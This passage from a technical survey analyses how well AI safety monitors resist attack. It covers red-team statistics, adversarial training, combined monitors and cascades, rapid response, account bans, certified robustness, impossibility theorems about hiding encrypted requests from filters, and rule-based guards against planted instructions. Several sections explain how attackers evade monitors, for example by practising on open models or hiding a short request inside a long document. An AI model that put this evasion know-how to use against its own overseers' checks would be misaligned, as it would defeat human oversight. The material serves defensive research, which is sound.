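| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap across most of their range, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, only one of them in the newest system, which received 22% of the queries. If the systems were equally hard to break, we would expect about three of the 14 to be in the newest system. The chance of finding one or none there would be about 15%, so the result is suggestive but not convincing. If testers had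 sent the newest system three times as many queries and found three vulnerabilities in it, the same calculation would give about 2%.

### When testers find nothing

Even if no query in a test exposes a vulnerability, the true rate at which queries expose vulnerabilities could still be fairly high. If each query exposes a vulnerability with probability p, the chance that n queries all fail to expose one is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

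Testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system in 198,000 queries, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.015 per 1,000 queries. They found four in the older design, a rate of 0.006 per 1,000. The result is therefore consistent with the final system being more than twice as easy to break as the older one. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would still have had about a one in three chance of finding none in the final system.

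The rule of three gives a tighter limit for the two-stage cascade, 0.005 per 1,000 queries, because testers sent it 569,000 queries. But the rule covers only further queries of the same kind from similar testers, and experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade.

A tester can learn just as little from finding that at least one attack succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. On average, each model faced about 19,000 attempts, so even if only one attempt in 5,000 worked, a model would have a 98% chance of failing at least once. With this many attempts, a tester learns more from how often each model failed and how much effort each failure took.

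### Why queries are not independent trials

The Poisson intervals are probably too narrow, because red-teamers don't send queries at random. They learn from each failure, and a successful attack may be the last of a thousand variations on one idea. Someone who finds a good idea may also turn it into several vulnerabilities. If only four people found the 13 vulnerabilities in the older design, and the random event is finding a productive attacker, then the count to analyse is four. Its interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, a ninefold range, compared with a threefold range for 13.

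The number of queries also depends on the rules of the programme. In Anthropic's earlier tests, participants' queries used up credits, but in the later ones they didn't. People who don't have to keep track of credits may send more careless queries, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query without making the monitor stronger. Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so participants may have been less likely to submit an attack that answered six out of eight. Other changes, such as a higher top reward and practice questions, should have helped the attackers. It is hard to tell whether these changes together made the later systems look better or worse. Cunningham and colleagues removed one distortion by counting queries only from people who had more than 5% of their requests refused, which leaves out those who used the access for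 something other than red-teaming.

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows how badly a success rate per attempt can mislead. When PromptGuard protected an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of human submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% for the same task without the detector. The detector probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. Contestants scored more points for shorter attacks, so those who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. A tester could avoid this distortion by counting how many people succeeded and how long each took to first succeed.

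### Averages hide the best attackers

An average over attackers can also hide the ones who matter most. Suppose 100 people each make one attempt to get past a monitor. It catches 95 of them 99% of the time, but the other five are skilled and it catches them only 10% of the time. Overall detection is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 10% = 94.6%

which sounds respectable. On average about 5.5 attempts get through, and 4.5 of those come from the five skilled attackers.

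Averaging over queries makes the monitor look even better if unskilled attackers send more of them. If the 95 unskilled attackers send 1,000 queries each and the five skilled ones send 50 each, the monitor catches 98.8% of all queries but still misses nine out of ten from the skilled attackers. Recruiting more beginners for the next round would raise the figure again, even if the monitor stayed the same.

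Once a skilled attacker publishes a working method or builds it into a program, many of the other 95 attackers can use it too. If half of them did, and the monitor caught them as rarely as it catches the experts, the overall detection rate would fall to about 52%. A tester should therefore report the best attackers' results separately, along with how many people tried and how experienced they were.

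## What makes a monitor harder to defeat?

A developer can make a monitor harder to defeat by training it on attacks, using a larger model, combining it with other monitors, fixing weaknesses quickly, or deterring repeated attempts. Training on attacks can work very well, but mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. Adding monitors helps less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates, because they tend to miss the same cases. Deterring repeated attempts could help a lot, but only if attackers can't easily open new accounts or practise elsewhere.

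### Training on attacks

Ordinary training reduces a monitor's errors on examples as they are. Adversarial training reduces its errors on the hardest variant of each example. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

average over examples (x, y) of the maximum, over x′ in V(x), of loss(θ, x′, y)

Here y is the correct label, the loss measures how wrong the monitor's answer is, and V(x) is the set of variants of x that keep the same label. The attacker maximises the loss by looking for the variant that fools the monitor most, and the developer then adjusts the weights to minimise that loss.

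The developer has to generate attacks during training because the hardest variant changes whenever the monitor's weights change. Suppose a monitor flags requests that score above 0 and gives a harmful request a score of 2. One disguise lowers the score by 3 and another lowers it by 2.5. A developer who collected attacks beforehand might have only the stronger disguise. After training on it, the monitor catches every attack in the collection, but the other disguise still lowers the score to −0.5, so the request gets through. A developer who searches for attacks again after each update will find that disguise too.

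Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that relied on training against existing attacks. They argue that only training against new attacks, optimised while the model trains, has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on language models that classify text, for example as spam or legitimate mail. The main attack uses the model's gradients to choose a short string, which it adds to the end of a message. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary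 messages usually held steady or improved.

This protection carried over to a weaker attack but depended on where the string appeared. Large models kept most of their protection when the string came nine tenths of the way through the message, but no model was reliably protected when it came at the start. A developer should therefore vary the form of the attacks as well as their wording.

Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of a given size, doubling the computing used for adversarial training less than doubled the computing an attacker needed. If both sides keep doubling their computing, the advantage shifts toward the attacker. However, larger models were harder to attack after this training, so defenders could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues.

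Training on attacks can also cause false alarms if the monitor learns to treat every unusual format as harmful. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a method that disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the monitor can't use the disguise to tell them apart. Training still offers limited protection against unfamiliar attacks. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that training nearly closed one weakness in a guard model, but only for the families of attack that the researchers had listed.

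### Are larger monitors harder to fool?

Larger monitors are not reliably harder to fool. Before adversarial training, Howe and colleagues' attack fooled their smallest film-review classifier almost every time and their largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer attacked examples, but each round took more compute.

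Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that in two model families the smaller version was more accurate than the larger one. The comparison for Llama Guard 3 is misleading. The version with 1 billion parameters was 59.9% accurate and the one with 8 billion was 48.4% accurate, but the smaller version flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one only 3%. At the same false-positive rate, the larger version might well have been more accurate.

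The comparison is fairer for Google's ShieldGemma because its two versions had similar false-positive rates. The 2-billion-parameter version caught 44.9% of harmful prompts, while the 9-billion-parameter version caught 32.2%. But rewording the smaller model's instructions moved its overall accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%, a much wider range than the accuracy gap of about 8 points between the two sizes.

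Familiarity with the test seemed to matter more than model size. The most accurate guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Some of those misses are debatable. One of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question an honest person might ask.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters that read a model's reasoning. Larger monitors detected more reward hacking, but the gain beyond 14 billion parameters was small. Stronger models were also harder to monitor, so a developer may need better monitors just to maintain the same detection rate.

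### Does more time to reason help?

A monitor that reasons before it answers can use more computation on a difficult case. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two OpenAI reasoning models while giving them more time to think. Although the researchers had not trained the models on attacks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many tests as thinking time increased, with important exceptions.

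*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning made the models less robust. An operator can usually avoid this by hiding the monitor's reasoning.

Extra reasoning time does not make up for weak training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that it helps most in models that are already robust, which is a reason to combine it with adversarial training. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), more reasoning protected OpenAI's models well against one attack but helped other model families inconsistently or not at all.

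These experiments mostly tested whether models resist attacks on themselves. The results may carry over to monitors that reason about a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but monitoring is a different task and would need direct testing. Long reasoning also takes too much compute to run on every exchange, so it fits best in the last stage of a cascade.

### Combining monitors

Suppose an operator runs two monitors and flags an exchange if either one does. Harm gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula

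joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√( m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂) )

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each monitor misses 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table also gives the miss rate for an operator who flags an exchange only when both monitors do.

| Correlation between misses | Miss rate if either monitor can flag | Miss rate if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
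| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 (the same misses) | 10% | 10% |

Letting either monitor raise a flag also increases false alarms. Suppose each monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the operator wants to keep the total at 0.1%. If their false alarms never overlap, each monitor's rate must fall to 0.05%. With the bell-curve scores used earlier, each monitor then misses 14% of harmful exchanges instead of 10%. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 8%, only slightly better than the 10% missed by one monitor alone.

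The correlation is therefore crucial, and research on AI judges suggests that it is often high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for how many independent votes k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

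Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A developer who pairs two of the best models may therefore get less variety than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

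These studies did not include attackers, who can search for an input that fools every monitor at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to an older open model, including a guard model, two probes and a filter for improbable wording. By itself, the guard model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. One probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved the probe's scores for those prompts into the normal range.

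The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. Much of this overlap was because the model answered some requests more readily than others, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards share a flaw. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack of safeguards, more attacks got through than predicted from the results for each safeguard alone, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

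Combining monitors that use different kinds of evidence is more promising, as Anthropic showed by pairing a probe with a text classifier. Fixed rules fail for different reasons than either of these monitors, and some come with guarantees.

### Setting the first threshold in a cascade

A typical cascade flags only what both stages catch. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

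The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so the operator should set the first stage's threshold low. If the first stage caught 99% instead of 95%, the cascade would catch 89.1%. The first stage would also pass on more harmless traffic, but a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, passing on 10% of traffic instead of 1% would give the second stage about 900,000 more exchanges to check.

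The developer needs to choose this threshold using disguised harmful requests, because ordinary traffic is a poor guide to where it should be. If attackers can disguise 40% of harmful requests well enough that the first stage doesn't flag them, the cascade can't catch more than 60%, however good the second stage is. The developer then needs to check how much harmless traffic the first stage sends to the second at that threshold.

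Using two different kinds of judge doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made many of the same errors, so cascades that combined them gained little.

### Repairing a monitor quickly

No training set will include every attack, so developers also need to repair monitors after an attack succeeds. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They trained a guard model on one successful example of each of several attack strategies, plus up to 1,000 machine-written variants of each example. This cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the guard model had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

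Retraining the guard model without the variants left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. But the modified attacks were fixed in advance, so no one adapted them to the retrained model.

Monitors also need updating even when attackers are only following new trends. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on new examples it had labeled itself raised detection from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, matching the result of retraining with human labels.

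Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly. About three quarters of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by popularity on a website. Attackers trying to evade this detector would probably change their methods faster.

The detector did badly on new kinds of attack. Against two automated methods absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful replies. Self-labelling can make this worse, because any attack the detector misses is labelled harmless in the next training set.

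Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that examines a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tests the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt. It caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks that produced harmful replies. Because it acts only after the model has replied, it is better suited to finding new attacks for training the detector than to blocking them.

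*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for unfamiliar inputs. Existing guard models stopped as few as 12% of attacks that were not in their training data. AdaptiveGuard learned to stop new attacks after a median of two updates.

Rapid response can't undo harm that has already happened, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate when a single reply can cause serious damage. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, as does end-of-day self-assessment.

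### Making repeated attempts costly

Attackers usually need to experiment, and an operator can make that risky. Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of noticing each attempt and ends the attacker's access after noticing one. The attacker's chance of making 50 attempts without being noticed is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. A monitor that catches only a tenth of attempts can therefore be a strong deterrent.

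This calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be noticed. If half of attackers know how to avoid notice completely and the operator notices 20% of the others' attempts, the average detection rate is still 10%, but half of all attackers now get through.

The operator also can't safely ban people after one flag. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 exchanges. If the operator waits for three flags instead, and each attempt has a 10% chance of being flagged, about 11% of attackers would get through 50 attempts without being banned, up from 0.5%. Having a person review each flag would protect honest users without giving attackers as many extra attempts, but it costs more.

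Cheap accounts weaken the deterrent further. If an attacker opens a new account after every ban, they will lose five accounts on average over 50 attempts. At $20 each, that is $100. What the attacker learns on one account is also still useful on the next. The operator can make repeated attempts harder by checking identities or payment details, and by linking accounts that send similar prompts.

Attackers can also practise on openly available models, where the operator can't see them. If practice cuts the attempts needed on the real service from 50 to 5, the chance of getting through rises from 0.5% to 59%. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that prompts developed on a small open model got past four guard models and moderation services about 82% of the time on average. Not every attack transfers so well. For example, the images that forced false alarms in one guard model rarely fooled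 others. A developer can measure this risk by building attacks on open models and trying them on its own monitor.

### Secrecy and randomness

Hiding a monitor's scores slows an attacker's search, because an attacker who sees only refusals can't tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Suppose there are 20 possible changes to a request, and several are needed to get it past the monitor. With scores, the attacker can measure each change separately in about 20 attempts. Without scores, the attacker has to search among about a million combinations, but rarely has to try them all. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers, for example, found useful words using only a filter's yes-or-no decisions.

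Delaying enforcement hides more from attackers. An attacker who loses an account the day after an attack may not know which prompt was responsible, but will already have received the harmful reply.

The usual objection to secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A design may leak, and it is harder to replace than a key. Replacing a monitor whose weights have leaked is probably less effective than changing a key, because the new monitor is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses. Such shared weaknesses allowed Carlini and Wagner to beat a detector by practising on a copy.

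Real secrets have also failed to protect monitors. Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If instructions planted in the text stop the model from repeating the key, the system raises a flag. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case by training an attacking model to write instructions that still let the model repeat the key.

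Secrecy still has some value. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, warns against relying on it but points out that a safety check is harder to exploit for a system that has only partial knowledge of it and can't practise on it. A developer can give red-teamers full access to a monitor and still withhold its scores and weights from the public.

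Randomness is closer to a real key, because the operator can make a new random choice at any time. But it can also help an attacker who gets many attempts. Suppose a disguise fools one of four monitors, and the operator picks one of the four at random for each request. Each attempt has a 25% chance of getting through, so an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Running all four monitors and blocking anything that any of them flags would stop the disguise every time. If that costs too much or blocks too many honest users, the operator could assign each account one monitor for a while, so that resubmitting the same prompt gains nothing.

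Another approach is to make random changes to the input. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards swaps characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a vote. It lowered attack success from 74% to 65% on their main model but had no measurable benefit on a second model when they tested it on identical inputs.

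## Can a monitor's robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove that a classifier's label won't change when an attacker alters its input, but only for alterations up to a set size. For text, that limit is often just a few words, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Other researchers have proved that there are models no fast filter could protect. The strongest guarantees so far come from monitors with a much narrower job than recognising harm in general.

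### Voting over noisy copies

Some defences make random changes to several copies of an input and take a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn such a vote into a guarantee. Their method adds random noise to every number in the input, has an ordinary classifier label many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. With two possible labels, an attacker can't change the result by moving the input a distance of less than

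R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius R is about 1.16. If p is 90% instead, R falls to 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an input and of a slightly altered version overlap a great deal. In the worst case, a change of size d cuts the winning share to

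Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, a change of size 1 could cut the share from 99% to 63%, which is still enough to win the vote. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds even against an attacker who has the weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

The method was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range. At that distance, the smoothed classifier was both correct and provably stable on 37% of photographs, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 57%. At a distance of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

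The guarantee also takes a lot of compute, because the operator has to estimate p by running the classifier many times. To be 95% confident that p is at least 99%, about 300 noisy copies must all get the same label. A monitor that normally adds 1% to the compute needed to run a model would then add 300%. The proof also shows only that the label is stable, so if a smoothed monitor confidently misses a harmful request, it will also miss every variant within the radius.

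### Counting changed words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of noise has no clear meaning for text, because you can't add 0.5 to a word. A developer could work with activations instead. A linear probe doesn't need noise, because the distance from an activation h to the point where the probe's label changes can be calculated exactly as |w·h + b| / |w|. But attackers change words, and even a typo can move an activation a long way, so a guarantee against small movements may cover very few real edits.

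Certificates for text usually count changed words. One approach hides most of a message at random, labels what remains, and repeats this many times. If a message has n words, s of them stay visible and an attacker changes d words, the share of copies in which no changed word is visible is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The table shows the result for a 20-word message with four visible words, when the classifier labels 95% of the original copies correctly.

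| Words changed | Copies with a changed word visible | Lowest possible share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 51% | 44% |

The vote is safe against any two word substitutions but not three. If half of the words stayed visible in each copy, a single changed word could affect half of the copies, and the method couldn't guarantee anything. A classifier has to work from very little of the message to get a guarantee against even a few substitutions.

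*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hidden words with synonyms so that the classifier receives a complete sentence. It reports average radii of 1.58 words for judging the sentiment of short texts, 3.51 for sorting news articles and 1.16 for maths problems. These figures may be too high, because the proof assumes that two messages become identical once the method replaces the words that differ. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so changing that word could change the synonym too. Two older attack programs that alter words and spelling still succeeded 27–41% of the time.

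Even a sound certificate for changes of up to two words would cover very few of the ways to reword a request. If 20 words of a request each have four acceptable substitutes, there are about 95 trillion possible versions, and only 3,121 of them differ from the original in two words or fewer.

Longer texts allow larger certificates. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete words at random, which lets them cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. If the method deletes each word with probability q, the vote withstands r substitutions when

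p − (1 − q^r) > 0.5

With p at 95%, deleting 90% of words protects against five substitutions, and deleting 99% protects against 59. Few short messages would be recognisable after such heavy deletion, but a long article might be, so *AdaptDel* uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts. On four tasks, including spam detection, this increased the average radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, with at most a small loss of accuracy.

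For a monitor, this kind of stability can be dangerous. Suppose someone hides a ten-word harmful request in a long, innocent document. Deleting 99% of words removes the whole request from 90% of the copies, so the vote will probably find the document harmless. In general, a certificate guaranteeing that a harmless document keeps its label after any ten insertions also covers the insertion of a ten-word request for help with a crime. A monitor should keep its label when someone rewords a harmful request, but change it when a small addition makes a harmless text harmful. Counting edits can't distinguish these cases. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

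A guarantee can instead rest on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and takes a vote across the model's responses. Its original proof relied on the assumption that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability ε that the attack still succeeds after such changes.

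With nine independent copies and ε at 20%, a majority vote stops the attack 98% of the time. But if an attacker finds a jailbreak that gets past each copy 60% of the time, the vote raises the attack's success rate from 60% to 73%. Measuring ε on known attacks can't rule out such a jailbreak.

An operator wants a guarantee that holds for every paraphrase. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) defines a guard model as perfectly robust if it gives a reply and all its paraphrases the same label. But the paper generates only a sample of paraphrases and uses a language model to check that they keep the meaning. This can reveal failures, but it can't prove that no other paraphrase would change the label.

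### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that developers can't protect every model with an input filter that uses less compute than the model itself. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of work to solve. Extra computers don't help much, because each step uses the result of the one before. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With primes 5 and 11, n is 55. A solver who starts from 2 and does this ten times gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16.

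The maker can skip most of this work. Squaring 2 ten times means calculating 2 to the power 1,024. Because the maker knows the primes, they can divide 1,024 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, take the remainder, 24, and calculate 2 to the power 24 instead. In a real puzzle, the solver might need billions of squarings while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers have found no comparable shortcut for the solver on ordinary computers, but they haven't proved that none exists.

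Ball and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell from the innocent ones. The filter can query the model during training, but it can't read its weights or activations while in use.

The proof relies on the random choices in text generation. If four next words are equally likely, choosing one takes two random bits, and anyone who knows the probabilities can recover those bits from the chosen word. A prompt can therefore carry a hidden string. In the proof, the string contains a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. An encrypted string looks random, so the prompt looks like an innocent one. The model recovers the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it, but the filter doesn't have time to solve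 the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues show that a filter that rewrites prompts also fails if the hidden string can survive the kinds of edit the filter makes, as a robust watermark would.

Theorem 4 concerns filters that read replies. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's replies are harmful. No practical filter can tell these replies from the original model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, but here the puzzle is in the reply, and the definition of harm depends on the puzzle's solution.

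### What the theorems rule out

Both theorems concern models that the researchers designed to defeat filters. Theorem 1 shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether one can protect Claude or Gemini. An ordinary model has no built-in procedure for recovering hidden strings from the word choices in a prompt. Because a real model can do only limited calculation between tokens, it would probably have to solve the puzzle in its written reasoning or with a tool, where another monitor might detect it.

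The required gap in speed is also large. The formal version of Theorem 1 covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is roughly the model's running time and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, that would mean far fewer than a million steps. The theorem may well not cover a guard model that uses a tenth as much compute as the model it protects.

Two other results from Ball and colleagues hold regardless of the filter's speed relative to the model's, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. If the model and attacker share a secret key, or the model holds the private key that matches a public key, no practical prompt filter works. This arrangement resembles a backdoor, so the results matter most to a developer who can't trust the model's training.

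Theorem 4 doesn't require a speed gap, but it uses an unusual kind of harm. In the main construction, recognising the harm could take exponentially long, so a person reading the reply couldn't recognise it either. The theorem therefore fits weapon-making instructions poorly, because someone has to understand them to use them. It fits better where the consequences are hard to foresee, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. An easier puzzle would make the harm quicker to recognise, but the theorem would then cover only correspondingly faster filters.

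The researchers accept that their models may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have come before real ones. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which someone stole over $60 million using a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but Anthropic's red-teamers have exploited a milder version of the same gap between model and monitor, using requests that the model could piece together but the input classifier couldn't.

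Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that black-box filters won't be enough. Their theorems leave open whether a probe would succeed, because a probe reads the model's activations and so isn't a black-box filter. After the model decrypts a request, those activations may reveal what the request is.

They also argue that a filter as capable as the model would make little sense, because the developer could use the filter in place of the untrusted model. Self-assessment partly avoids this objection, since it uses the model's full ability with little extra computation. But it relies on the model to report honestly, which the models in these proofs wouldn't do.

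### Guaranteeing a single decision

Theorem 1 holds only if innocent prompts are varied, because a prompt with only a few possible wordings has no room for a hidden string. An operator can use the same idea to limit what an agent does. If an important decision has only a few options, and a fixed rule determines the right one from data the attacker can't change, planted text can't alter the decision.

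*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this to an agent that schedules maintenance for simulated jet engines. The agent reads sensor data and manuals, then writes a work order in which it must choose to maintain the engine now, inspect it or do nothing. A separate program uses the sensor data to estimate a range for the engine's remaining life. The rule requires maintenance if the top of the range is below 25 cycles, no action if the bottom is above 60 cycles, and an inspection otherwise.

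Suppose the range for remaining life is 42 to 98 cycles and a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement. The rule requires an inspection, so the monitor rejects the order and gives the agent one chance to correct it. The monitor would reject the order even if the agent reported the remaining life truthfully.

Attacks of this kind succeeded 29% of the time when the agent had only a defensive prompt, but none of 300 succeeded with the monitor in place. Arunkumar and colleagues stress that this result follows from the design, because the monitor rejects exactly what they count as a successful attack. The test could only have revealed mistakes in the software. The agent also broke the rule in 41% of cases with no attack, and the monitor corrected errors of this kind too.

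The guarantee covers only the urgency of the order. Attacks that changed a part number, a technician's certification or a service date succeeded 16% of the time with the monitor and 18% without it. Adding a second monitor, which tracks where each value came from, stopped all of these attacks, but the combined system sent 24% of those cases to a person.

The rule also fails if an attacker can change the sensor data. When the researchers tampered with the sensors, using the rule alone raised the attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. The agent had sometimes ordered an inspection as a precaution, but the monitor overruled it and enforced the wrong decision.

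The system also checks each estimate against physics. An engine's remaining life shouldn't rise and should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the system escalates any estimate that departs too far from the engine's recent history. With both checks, sensor attacks succeeded 12% of the time. The table compares the physics check with other defences by how often an attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance on a healthy engine.

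| Defence | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Training on attacked data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical detector for unusual data | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector was perfect against the fixed attack, but it gave no limit on how far an adaptive attacker could shift the estimate while staying under its threshold. The physics check limits each shift, but an attacker can still make many small ones, because each accepted reading becomes part of the history for the next. Attackers who did this could trigger unnecessary maintenance in 63.8% of cases. Updating the history only at inspections every 25 cycles lowered this rate to 48%.

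Arunkumar and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. The operator picks a target, such as 5%, and the method sets the threshold using complete histories from normal engines. On average, the system will then escalate no more than 5% of a normal engine's readings, as long as future engines resemble those used to set the threshold. A 5% target requires at least 19 histories, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999. The guarantee doesn't apply under attack, and an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption forced the system to escalate 96% of cases.

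### Turning rules into formal checks

*ConfGuard* needs a person to write its rule in advance. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules from a user's instructions. The model breaks the instructions into simple facts to check, extracts those facts from the agent's actions and their results, and then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for stating properties that a computer can prove. A program called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

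For example, a user asks an agent to book a trip for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, a day before the flight arrives. The booking meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule, so the monitor rejects it. A language model judging the whole trip at once might overlook the one-day difference.

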